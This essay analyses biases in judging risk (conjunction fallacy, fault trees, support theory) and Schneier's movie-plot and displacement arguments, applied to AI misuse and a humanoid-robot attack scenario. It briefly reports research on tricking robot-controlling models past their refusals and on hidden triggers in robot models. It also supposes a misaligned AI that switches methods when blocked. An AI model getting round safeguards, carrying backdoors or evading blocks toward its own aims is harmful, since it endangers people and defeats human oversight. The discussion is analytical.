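Critics have asked whether people in these experiments reason badly or just read the questions differently from the researchers. Most of the argument concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Perhaps some of them took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Others may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible", as it sometimes does in everyday speech.

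The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the answers researchers in this line of work call errors do not violate probability theory.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tested several explanations that don't involve a reasoning error. They asked doctors to rank how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. On average across five such problems, 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a common one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the question, and 60 said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms besides the ones described.

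In another test, the researchers avoided the word "probability". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and let students bet on a sequence of colours. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could appear only if the shorter sequence appeared too. Among the 125 students who played for a real $25 prize, 65% bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its share of green was closer to the die's. A misunderstanding of the word "probability" can't easily explain this result.

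Wording makes a large difference, though. The researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% of students gave the second group the higher figure. The share fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate beforehand how many of the men were over 55.

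Tversky and Kahneman think counting people helps us see that one group lies inside the other. A defender of Gigerenzer's position could say instead that "how many of 100" has fewer possible meanings than "how probable". Both explanations give reason to expect fewer errors when a question asks for counts. The experiments can't show how common the error is in ordinary life because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the problems to produce it.

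### When a list leaves something out

In 1978, three psychologists studied how missing detail affects judgments of probability. They used a fault tree, which is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure in their tree was a car that won't start.

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe asking college students to imagine 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and to say how many were due to each cause. The full tree of causes had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief (such as vandalism), and a seventh called "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. A student who noticed the gap would have counted all the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems".

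| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the cut tree | Figure if nothing had been overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly attributed the missing failures to the branches they could still see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did somewhat better but still assigned less than half of what they should have to "all other problems". The groups were small: 16 mechanics saw the cut tree, and 29 and 26 students saw the two student versions. In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a cut tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

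The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects. But when the researchers split one branch into two, people gave its causes more weight in total. Listing causes separately seems to matter more than describing them at greater length.

Later researchers accepted that people underestimate "all other problems" but disagreed about why. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Causes left off the tree may not come to mind. People may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a drained battery under "battery" even if a vandal left the lights on. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

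That last explanation makes the reader's behaviour quite sensible, since a good mechanic's list probably does contain the main faults. Trusting a list of AI misuses in the same way is less sensible when its authors warn that it is incomplete, and a reader who does so will feel safer than the authors do.

### Support theory and unpacking

The usual explanation of why separate items get more weight is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994). Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability to an event, however anyone describes it. In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

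support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Unpacking means splitting a general possibility into named cases. Suppose that "the firm loses money to fraud this year" has a support of 2 and "it does not" has a support of 8. The judged chance of fraud is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If someone then splits fraud into fake invoices, stolen passwords, dishonest employees and anything else, with supports of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the total support for fraud becomes 3.5. The judged chance rises to 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%, although the firm's situation hasn't changed. Unpacking "it does not" into several ways the firm might avoid losses would lower the figure again.

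Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, give two reasons for the effect. A list can remind people of cases they had forgotten and make cases they already knew about stand out more. To test this, the researchers told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half were given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" received a total of 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

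Being reminded of overlooked possibilities can't fully explain the effect. In a second test, each of 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than that. Everybody knows that these outcomes are possible, yet the four average estimates added up to 164%, when the true probabilities must add up to 100%. But when half of 149 medical students estimated the chance that a similar patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half the chance that he would die there, the two averages added up to 99%. The theory predicts both results, because with only two possibilities there is nothing left to unpack.

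Lists also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% said yes when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also named four more serious conditions. The researchers treat this as an error because the patient was the same in both versions. But she had also taken steroids for years, which can weaken the body's defences, so a student reminded by the list of an infection inside the skull may have made the better decision.

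For AI, these results suggest that people give too little weight to dangers that nobody can name. An analyst can split misuse into fraud, sabotage, weapons and surveillance, and people will assign some probability to each. "Something we haven't thought of" has to remain a single item. This partly supports Yasseri's side of the argument. The psychologists could measure how far people had underestimated "all other problems" because another group had seen the full tree. Nobody has the full tree for AI, so analysts have a reason to raise their estimates for unnamed dangers but no way to measure by how much.

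Support theory also predicts that a person worried about AI who lists twenty ways for it to go badly, and leaves "it goes fine" as one item, will probably overestimate the total danger. They could partly correct this by listing ways for things to go well, such as safeguards that work, criminals who give up, and systems that prove easy to control.

### Yudkowsky on detailed stories of the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies Tversky and Kahneman's work to people who predict the future. Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, says that extra detail "can make an event seem more plausible" although it makes the event less probable. He asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. A futurist who adds a date, an inventor and a motive gives the prediction three more ways to be wrong, but many listeners will find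 it more convincing. Yudkowsky also points out that an objection like Gigerenzer's doesn't easily explain the judgments of the forecasters in Istanbul. Each of them saw only one statement, so the comparison can't have led them to read "a break in relations" as "a break without an invasion".

This is a good reason to distrust stories that seem convincing mainly because they are well told, including the SweepBot story and what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls movie-plot threats. Slovic and colleagues describe how such stories can spread, using an example from the history of genetic engineering. People at first praised leading researchers for telling the public about a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. Then the discussion moved to ever more frightening scenarios, many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted having raised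 it.

The conjunction rule also applies to general worries. The claim "AI will become more intelligent than people, behave in ways nobody foresaw, cause great harm by doing so, and resist every attempt to stop it" describes no specific scenario, but it has four parts, and all of them must be true. The vague wording hides how much the claim requires. It is still broader than a story about one robot, since each part could come true in many ways, but anyone who makes the claim has to argue for each part.

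### One story and a whole class

Misuse can still be likely even if each misuse story is unlikely. The probability of a class of harm is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen, as long as no two of them can happen together. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed.

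Suppose there are 40 separate ways for criminals to cause a serious AI-assisted disaster in the next ten years, each with a probability of 0.5%. If no two can happen together, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A critic could correctly argue that any one of the 40 will almost certainly never happen, but ruling it out entirely would lower the total by only about half a percentage point.

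Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A company's plan to release a model safely is a series of likely steps, and each way it could fail may look far-fetched.

But the 40 stories have to be separate. If someone writes one story about a robot bought in Potsdam and another about the same robot bought in Bonn, the two stories split the probability of a robot attack rather than doubling it. The fault-tree researchers found that people tend to miss this, since splitting a branch in two made its causes seem more important. A long list of misuses may reflect many real dangers or just a writer's good imagination, and we can't tell which by counting the entries.

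### Estimating the class before the cases

An analyst can reduce both errors by estimating the whole class first, then its cases, and then adjusting the estimates until they agree. In the heart-attack questions, asking students how many men were over 55 before asking about the combination reduced the error rate from 65% to 31%, even when they answered in percentages.

Suppose a firm wants to know its chance of losing money to payment fraud next year, and that 6 of 100 similar firms lost money that way last year. The firm's analyst writes down 6% before considering any particular fraud. She then estimates the probability that the firm's first loss will come from each source: 4% for a fake supplier, 3% for a stolen password, 3% for someone posing as the chief executive, 2% for a dishonest employee and 1% for anything else. The first loss can have only one source, so these probabilities should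 add up to 6%. They add up to 13%, so at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

She should find out why the two figures differ rather than split the difference. If the 100 firms are a good guide to next year, her estimates for the separate cases are too high, and she can scale them all down by the same proportion, which brings the fake supplier to a little under 2%. But if a new AI system has just made convincing messages much easier to produce, last year's record is out of date and the 6% may be too low. She should also check the 1% for "anything else", since people tend to set that figure too low. She could look back at past losses and count how many came by a route that was not on anybody's list at the time.

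Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Similarly, an AI risk analyst could compare misuse as a whole with accidents as a whole, or one kind of fraud with one kind of malfunction. She shouldn't compare "a criminal uses an AI agent to empty a firm's account" with "AI causes harm by accident".

Asking for counts helps people see that one group lies inside another, but counts can also affect decisions in other ways. Hogarth reports a study in which forensic psychologists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients had offended again, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% when they read that there was a 20% chance of reoffending. Presenting an estimate both ways is safer.

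The method is hardest to use for the disasters that worry people most, because there is no record like that of the 100 firms from which to estimate the probability of the whole class. Experts may give a 2% probability when asked about an AI catastrophe in general, but probabilities that add up to 15% when asked about ten separate kinds. We can't tell from the psychology which figure is closer to the truth. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, so the analyst should report both figures and the question that produced each.

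## Whether attackers simply switch to another method

Even if a scenario's probability is estimated accurately, guarding against it may do no good, because a blocked attacker may switch to another target or method. This is called displacement. For example, a criminal who can't get past the accounts clerk may steal a password instead. Bruce Schneier's argument against planning for particular plots depends heavily on displacement.

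### Schneier's argument

The hijackers of September 11, 2001 took over four airliners with weapons such as small knives and box cutters, so US airports banned small sharp objects. Richard Reid hid a bomb in his shoes, so passengers had to take off theirs. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) objected that this kind of security "only works if we guess right." If a government spends billions on guarding subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) defined a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario". He included attacks that had already happened, because people then prepare for the same plot again.

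Schneier estimated that the United States has about 200,000 stadiums, schools, malls and similar places where people crowd together, and that guarding them all full-time would take a million police officers and cost $100 billion a year. He accepts that guarding works when there are few targets. If police defended five targets out of seven, terrorists could do much less damage, but they wouldn't notice five defended targets out of a million.

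Attackers can also see many defences and avoid them. When New York police announced random bag searches on the subway in July 2005, their commissioner stressed that passengers were free to turn around and leave. Schneier pointed out that a bomber could do the same and come back through another entrance. Officials had turned off mobile phone service in tunnels around the city, in case a bomber used a phone as a trigger. A kitchen timer would work just as well, and the shutdown took away one way for people in the tunnels to call for help.

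The remaining premise is that attackers lose little by switching. In *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* (2008), Schneier states the strongest version, that the number of potential targets is infinite, the odds of an attack on any one of them are zero, and attackers lose nothing by switching. He concludes that governments should pay for intelligence and investigation, which can stop people whatever they are planning, and for emergency response, which limits the harm from any attack. In 2006, British police used intelligence and investigation to arrest a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Schneier argues that they would have caught the group whatever its target or method.

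His best example of the value of emergency response is Hurricane Katrina. Days after the storm, he asked in a Minneapolis newspaper why the response had failed after the country had spent tens of billions of dollars on homeland security. Power cuts had shut down the New Orleans police's main communications system, and the police had no backup. Federal officials couldn't work out who was in charge. A backup radio system would have helped after a bombing or a hurricane, so nobody had to predict which would come first.

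The 9/11 attacks provide some support for this. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, the New York police had not expected such an attack, but their radios and procedures adapted fairly well because they regularly sent thousands of officers to control crowds at major events. The fire department's commanders, by contrast, had trouble reaching their own units.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

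Schneier's claim that attackers can switch without any expense or effort can't be literally true. One of his readers objected that terrorists have to pay for forged documents and gather information about a new target. Schneier wrote in 2009 that attacks are hard to carry out because willing recruits are rare and plotters make mistakes. The 9/11 plotters began training in the fall of 1999, almost two years before the attacks, and spent between $400,000 and $500,000. They also had to find people who could fly a large jet and were willing to die. Schneier's argument needs only the weaker premise that switching is easy and cheap enough for most determined attackers to do it.

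Economists have tested that premise using data on hijackings. US airports began to install metal detectors in January 1973, and other countries soon followed. Before then, the world had more than 16 hijackings in an average quarter (Sandler, 2003, *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*). *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly records from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how several kinds of international terrorist attack changed after the detectors arrived. Hijackings fell by an estimated 14 per quarter, but hostage incidents that didn't involve planes rose by almost 12 and assassinations by 7.

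Walter Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that he and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do. If hijacking becomes harder, a group that wants hostages may kidnap people on the ground instead.

After the US government fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff rose, because attackers waited for their targets to leave the secured compounds. Sandler considers the attacks that replaced hijackings and embassy raids more harmful to society than the ones the defences prevented.

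Displacement cancels the benefit of a safeguard only if the new attacks do at least as much harm as the prevented ones would have done. Let *s* be the number of new attacks for each attack prevented, and *h* the average harm of a new attack divided by that of a prevented one. The share of the benefit that remains is 1 − *s* × *h*. Suppose a firm's rule about phoning suppliers prevents ten frauds of $1 million each, and six of the fraudsters switch to stealing passwords, which costs each victim $500,000. Then *s* is 0.6 and *h* is 0.5, so the rule still saves 70% of the $10 million.

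For the metal detectors, 19 new attacks replaced 14 hijackings, which makes *s* about 1.4. If displacement caused all 19, the detectors reduced total harm only if the average new attack did less than about three quarters of the harm of a hijacking. But Enders and Sandler also found that diplomatic incidents became less common after the detectors arrived, and according to Sandler, threats did too. The calculation leaves out both benefits.

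Other studies make it doubtful that the total number of attacks rose. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7, but the combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are not independent tests. Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

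Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the effect of the metal detectors using a different database and looking only at groups that had attacked aviation before. They found that some other kinds of attack became more common and others less common, depending on the method, target and weapon.

Metal detectors are also an odd example of a movie-plot defence, because they were a response to hijackings, which were already happening more than 60 times a year. The studies are good evidence that terrorists switch methods, but they don't show that the detectors were a mistake.

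### What burglars and shoplifters do

Criminologists have much more evidence about ordinary crime, and it is more encouraging for defenders. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular situation. They counted how often researchers who looked for displacement found signs of it, and how often they found signs of the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls at places or targets that the measure didn't protect. For example, burglars may avoid a whole neighbourhood because they don't know which streets have new cameras.

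The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results by what the offender might have changed.

| What might change | Times researchers looked | Displacement found | Benefits found to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
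| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26% is the share of checks in which researchers saw some sign of displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to another place was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

The near tie between displacement and diffusion depends on the figures for place. Without those figures, researchers found displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Displacement was more common than diffusion for both target and method, the changes that mostly worry Schneier. But even for these, researchers found no sign of displacement in at least two thirds of the checks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers simply switch.

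The true figures could be higher. Only about half of the more than 200 evaluations that Guerette and Bowers considered had looked for either effect, and according to the center's *Appendix A*, many had designs too weak for a confident answer. A burglar who moves to another city or takes up internet fraud may disappear from the local records. *When Crime Moves*, a later study, also suggests that journals may prefer to publish successful projects, which would hide some cases of displacement. But Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed policing aimed at particular areas and likewise concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable".

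The hijacking and burglary studies disagree less than they seem to, because offenders differ. The center says that switching depends on how motivated offenders are, how well they know other targets and methods, and what opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter won't travel across town if the local supermarket hires a guard. Career criminals are more likely to look for something else to steal, but they tend to choose crimes that use their existing skills. After banks improved security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and researchers found no sign that the robbers had moved on to banks. Terrorist groups with political aims are more like career criminals, and the groups behind the hijackings already knew other ways to take hostages.

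Who pays for the defence also matters. If a fraudster gives up on one firm and robs another, the first firm's spending has protected it, but society has gained nothing. Sandler sees the same problem between countries. In 2000, no international terrorist attacks took place on US soil, but 200 targeted American people and property abroad. A government therefore can't judge its defences only by what happens inside its borders, although these figures don't show that the attackers would otherwise have struck at home.

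### Whether imagination failed before 9/11

The 9/11 Commission's conclusion was almost the opposite of Schneier's. It called the government's most important failure "one of imagination". Nobody in charge of aviation security had seriously worked through what would happen if hijackers wanted to crash a plane. The Commission thought doing so could have led to stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights and crews trained for such a hijacking.

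Schneier blamed poor coordination and poor local control within the FBI, along with some luck for the attackers, rather than a lack of imagination. When the Department of Homeland Security invited science fiction writers to think up attacks, he called the exercise "embarrassing". He thinks more imagination mainly produces more movie plots, which frighten people and lead them to overestimate the danger. But he says such brainstorming can lead to new insights.

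The Commission's own evidence supports part of his case. Its chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* describes a 1998 government exercise based on a scenario in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as a possibility, but thought it unlikely because dead hijackers couldn't negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that one more warning about suicide hijackers would have been hard to notice among tens or hundreds of thousands of others.

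People had thought of the plot, but nobody had put the idea to use. The Commission describes a method that intelligence agencies developed after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would reveal the most dangerous plans, collect information about those signs, and build defences against the plans. A suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets would have been one obvious sign of an attack with a hijacked airliner. In August 2001, the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings because nobody had told the agencies to look for such a sign.

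This is a serious problem for Schneier's division between plots and intelligence, because investigators can't follow everything and a scenario can help them choose what to follow. His explanation and the Commission's are also more compatible than he suggests, since a better-coordinated FBI would still have needed a reason to connect a flight student with a terrorist plot.

Attackers can get around broad defences too. Schneier and Sandler both recommend cutting off terrorists' money, which should reduce every kind of attack. But al Qaeda had an estimated $30 million a year before 9/11, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the group could easily have replaced any one source of funds for the attacks, which cost at most $500,000. The Commission advised the government to expect more from tracking the money to find terrorists than from trying to cut it off.

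### Guarding against a repeat

A different objection to Schneier is that attackers copy one another. Once a method has worked, or just appeared in the news, other groups don't have to invent it. Sandler writes that media reports let terrorists quickly adopt each other's innovations. A plot that was once one possibility among millions may then become more likely than most others.

Schneier dismisses this reasoning in the case of liquids on planes. He thinks it is illogical to confiscate bottles in case another group attacks the same target in exactly the same way. He also lists attackers' changes of method, from guns and knives to box cutters, then shoe bombs, then liquids. But that history can also support screening, because if attackers gave up guns because airports screen for them, they might go back to guns if the screening stopped. Schneier seems to accept this to some extent, since in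 2009 he wanted airport security to return to its level before 9/11, when passengers still walked through metal detectors.

How long a defence against copycats should last depends on how much it costs and how easy the method is to copy. One reader of the *Guardian* article suggested checking liquids for a couple of weeks after the arrests, in case the police had missed members of the group. That seems too short for a method that strangers could learn from the news, but setting an end date is sensible because otherwise each new plot adds another permanent check.

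### Two questions about a new threat

If planners can neither ignore new scenarios nor prepare for each one, they need a way to choose among them. *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, a RAND Corporation paper (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), proposes two questions for deciding.

First, planners ask whether the new threat is a "niche threat" that existing security can cover. Suppose a fraudster calls the accounts clerk and uses AI to imitate a supplier's voice. If the firm already has its rule about phoning suppliers, it probably doesn't need a separate plan for fake voices. A threat isn't niche if it reveals an important new weakness, or if it is too likely or its consequences too serious to treat as a minor version of another threat.

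Planners rank the remaining threats by how likely attackers are to carry them out successfully. An attack that one person could manage with ordinary equipment ranks above one that needs ten specialists and perfect timing. Jackson and Frelinger want planners to learn from new ideas without pursuing all of them at once. Schneier, who had spent years mocking movie-plot threats, recommended their paper to his readers in *Research on Movie-Plot Threats*, saying it "could be interesting".

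The first question is useful even for a plot that sounds ridiculous. In 2009, Britain's Home Office warned that terrorists might use robots that look and move like people, possibly in place of suicide bombers. Schneier replied, "I'm sure I've seen this stuff in movies." Someone using Jackson and Frelinger's approach would instead first ask whether the guards who already check visitors for explosives would find a bomb inside a robot.

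The second question is harder to apply to AI because how easy an attack is to carry out can change quickly. A planner who ranked a cyberattack near the bottom because it needed an expert would have to move it up once a model could do the expert's part. The ranking therefore needs a date and a list of the abilities it assumes, so that planners know when to revise it.

### Attackers with AI, and AI without an attacker

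The research on displacement predates today's AI models, so applying it to them requires inference. General-purpose models probably make switching easier. Criminals often stay with familiar methods because learning new ones takes time, and a model that can write malicious code as easily as a letter reduces how much they have to learn. The criminal who used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations had limited technical skill, although there is no evidence that he had switched from another crime. The effect on switching should be strongest for attacks that consist mainly of words and code, and weaker for those that need physical materials.

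Attackers can also switch between models. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with fraud protects many possible victims without having to guess which firm a criminal will choose, which avoids part of Schneier's objection. But the criminal may try another developer's model. When only a few companies make models capable of a particular attack, safeguards at most of them remove most of the attacker's options, much as guarding five targets out of seven would. Those safeguards will do much less once anyone can download such a model and run it privately.

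AI might also affect how well Schneier's preferred defences work. Investigators often catch plotters because the plotters recruit others, raise money or talk to the wrong person. Someone who uses an AI system in place of some accomplices leaves fewer of these traces. But if the system belongs to a company, that company may have a record of everything the user asked the system to do.

Accidents have no attacker, so the argument about displacement doesn't apply to them. If engineers fix the fault that makes a self-driving car misread a junction, the repair may introduce a new fault, but no one will try to get around the repair. Guarding against a specific accident can therefore be more worthwhile than guarding against an equally likely attack.

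It is harder to predict whether an AI system that pursues an aim its developers did not intend would switch methods. If it can plan, it might find another route when one is blocked, as Enders and Sandler expect terrorists to do. But we don't know what would deter it, and we can't learn this from the crime studies, which explain switching by things like addiction, greed and knowledge of a neighbourhood. It might also need no recruits or bank account, and investigators would then have to look for signs in what it did on the computers it could reach.

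## A worked case: an armed robot that passes as a person

In 2009, Britain's Home Office warned about terrorist robots that look and move like people, an idea that was then closer to science fiction than to engineering. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could make a humanoid robot walk across a room, so this section examines how much of the scenario has become possible.

Suppose someone sends an armed humanoid robot into a public building, where everybody takes it for a person until it attacks. This requires four things. The robot has to move well enough to get around among people. Its control software has to accept a harmful task. It has to look and act enough like a person to fool people at close range. The attacker has to prefer this plan to a simpler one. By the conjunction rule, the scenario can't be more likely than the least likely of these four conditions.

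### Whether a robot can move well enough

In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. The year before, the time was over two and a half hours. But *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that the robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a human crew behind it in case something broke.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to conditions inside a building. The firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every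 navigation episode. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks and played a melody on a toy piano every time. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts, they got five dishes into a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

Real robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF had AI models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, repeating each task 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a T-shirt, which AI models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

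Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system in November 2026 succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks. Three months earlier the figure was 25%, and a year before that it was 17%. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

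So the first condition is partly met. A robot can cross a room, but it can't yet reliably do much once there. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. A kitchen robot that drops a plate can try again, but a robot posing as a person may give itself away by walking into a door frame.

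### Whether the software would accept the task

Barez and his colleagues tested whether the safeguards in language models still work when the model controls a robot. The robots refused plainly malicious commands, but the researchers got them to do hazardous things in other ways, using only text. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) says that researchers at Binghamton University reported in October 2026 that hidden triggers in a robot's AI model can make the robot act dangerously, and that they proposed a defence.

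Refusals are also harder to design for a robot than for a chatbot. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe. A robot pouring boiling water makes the same movement whether a mug or a child's hand is underneath, so its software has to judge the scene as well as the request. Barez says today's models are bad at this kind of judgement.

He therefore wants safety measures that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These should help a lot when an outsider has tricked the robot or the model has made a mistake. They are weaker against an attacker who owns the machine and has time to alter it. A willing controller looks like the easiest of the four conditions to meet.

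### Whether anyone would be fooled

The disguise is the part of the scenario with the least evidence behind it. The 2026 robot tests described above measure whether a machine finishes a task, not whether an onlooker would take it for a human. Their evidence about robot bodies suggests that passing as a person would be difficult. The G1 has three fingers on each hand, and even the best mechanical hands fall far short of human ones. Rachman and colleagues also say that a strong wind can confuse a state-of-the-art humanoid.

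The deception gets harder the longer it must last. A robot in a coat might pass as a person for a few seconds on a poor security camera, but it would have much more trouble at a reception desk, where someone can look at its face and hands. Conversation may be easier to fake, because language models already talk fluently, but a good voice doesn't help a robot whose face looks wrong. Commercial robotics may not make robots look more human, since a factory gains nothing from robots that its workers mistake for people.

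An attacker might not need to disguise a robot as a person. The fictional SweepBot got into the ministry by looking like another cleaning robot, which is far easier than looking like a human cleaner. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. If people get used to seeing humanoids in hotels and hospitals, an obvious robot may attract little attention, and a human disguise could become less useful even as it becomes more feasible.

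### Whether anybody would choose this plan

Some governments are interested in humanoids, but for work in plain view. Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, reports that US Homeland Security officials have attended at least one presentation by Foundation, a company that builds humanoids explicitly for war. Any contract was still some way off in August 2026. Foundation had also sent two robots to the front in Ukraine for reconnaissance, apparently the first humanoids in an active combat zone. Its founder, who has an obvious interest in saying so, says the company is also talking to the US Air Force, Navy and Army. Wilkins notes that even the best humanoids have short battery lives, clumsy hands and severe trouble moving around.

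Terrorists and criminals who can get a car or a hobby drone have little reason to wait for a robot that passes as a person, since those weapons are cheaper. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, discussed small drones in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). He wrote that terrorists already drive cars into crowds, and that the technology for crude autonomous weapons is too widespread to keep from them.

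A state that wanted to reach one well-protected person without risking an agent would have the most to gain. But it would have to rely on an expensive prototype with only one attempt, and it would leave behind a machine for investigators to examine. Many conventional methods would suit it better. For now the full scenario fails because the robot couldn't pass as a person and an attacker would have better options. Better robot control wouldn't fix either problem.

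### What is left when a detail goes

Rejecting the full story doesn't rule out its parts. An analyst can remove one detail at a time and ask whether the remaining threat is still serious.

| Detail removed | Threat that remains | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | An armed robot that passes as a person | Control is improving fast, but the disguise is unproven and simpler methods exist |
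| The body | Voice and video impersonation | Criminals already use it for fraud |
| The disguise | Armed drones and robots | Widespread in war, mostly with human operators |
| The human sender | A machine that does harm on its own | Mistakes are certain, but a robot with a harmful aim of its own is speculative |

Without the body, the impostor is a faked voice on the telephone or a faked face in a video call. This version needs no batteries or hands, and a criminal can try it on many people in a day and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. It still includes the part of the story that depends most on AI, imitating a particular person.

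Without the disguise, the threat is an openly armed machine. The war in Ukraine has produced many of these in the air and some at sea. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes a Ukrainian speedboat, steered remotely by human pilots, that shot down two Russian fighter jets.

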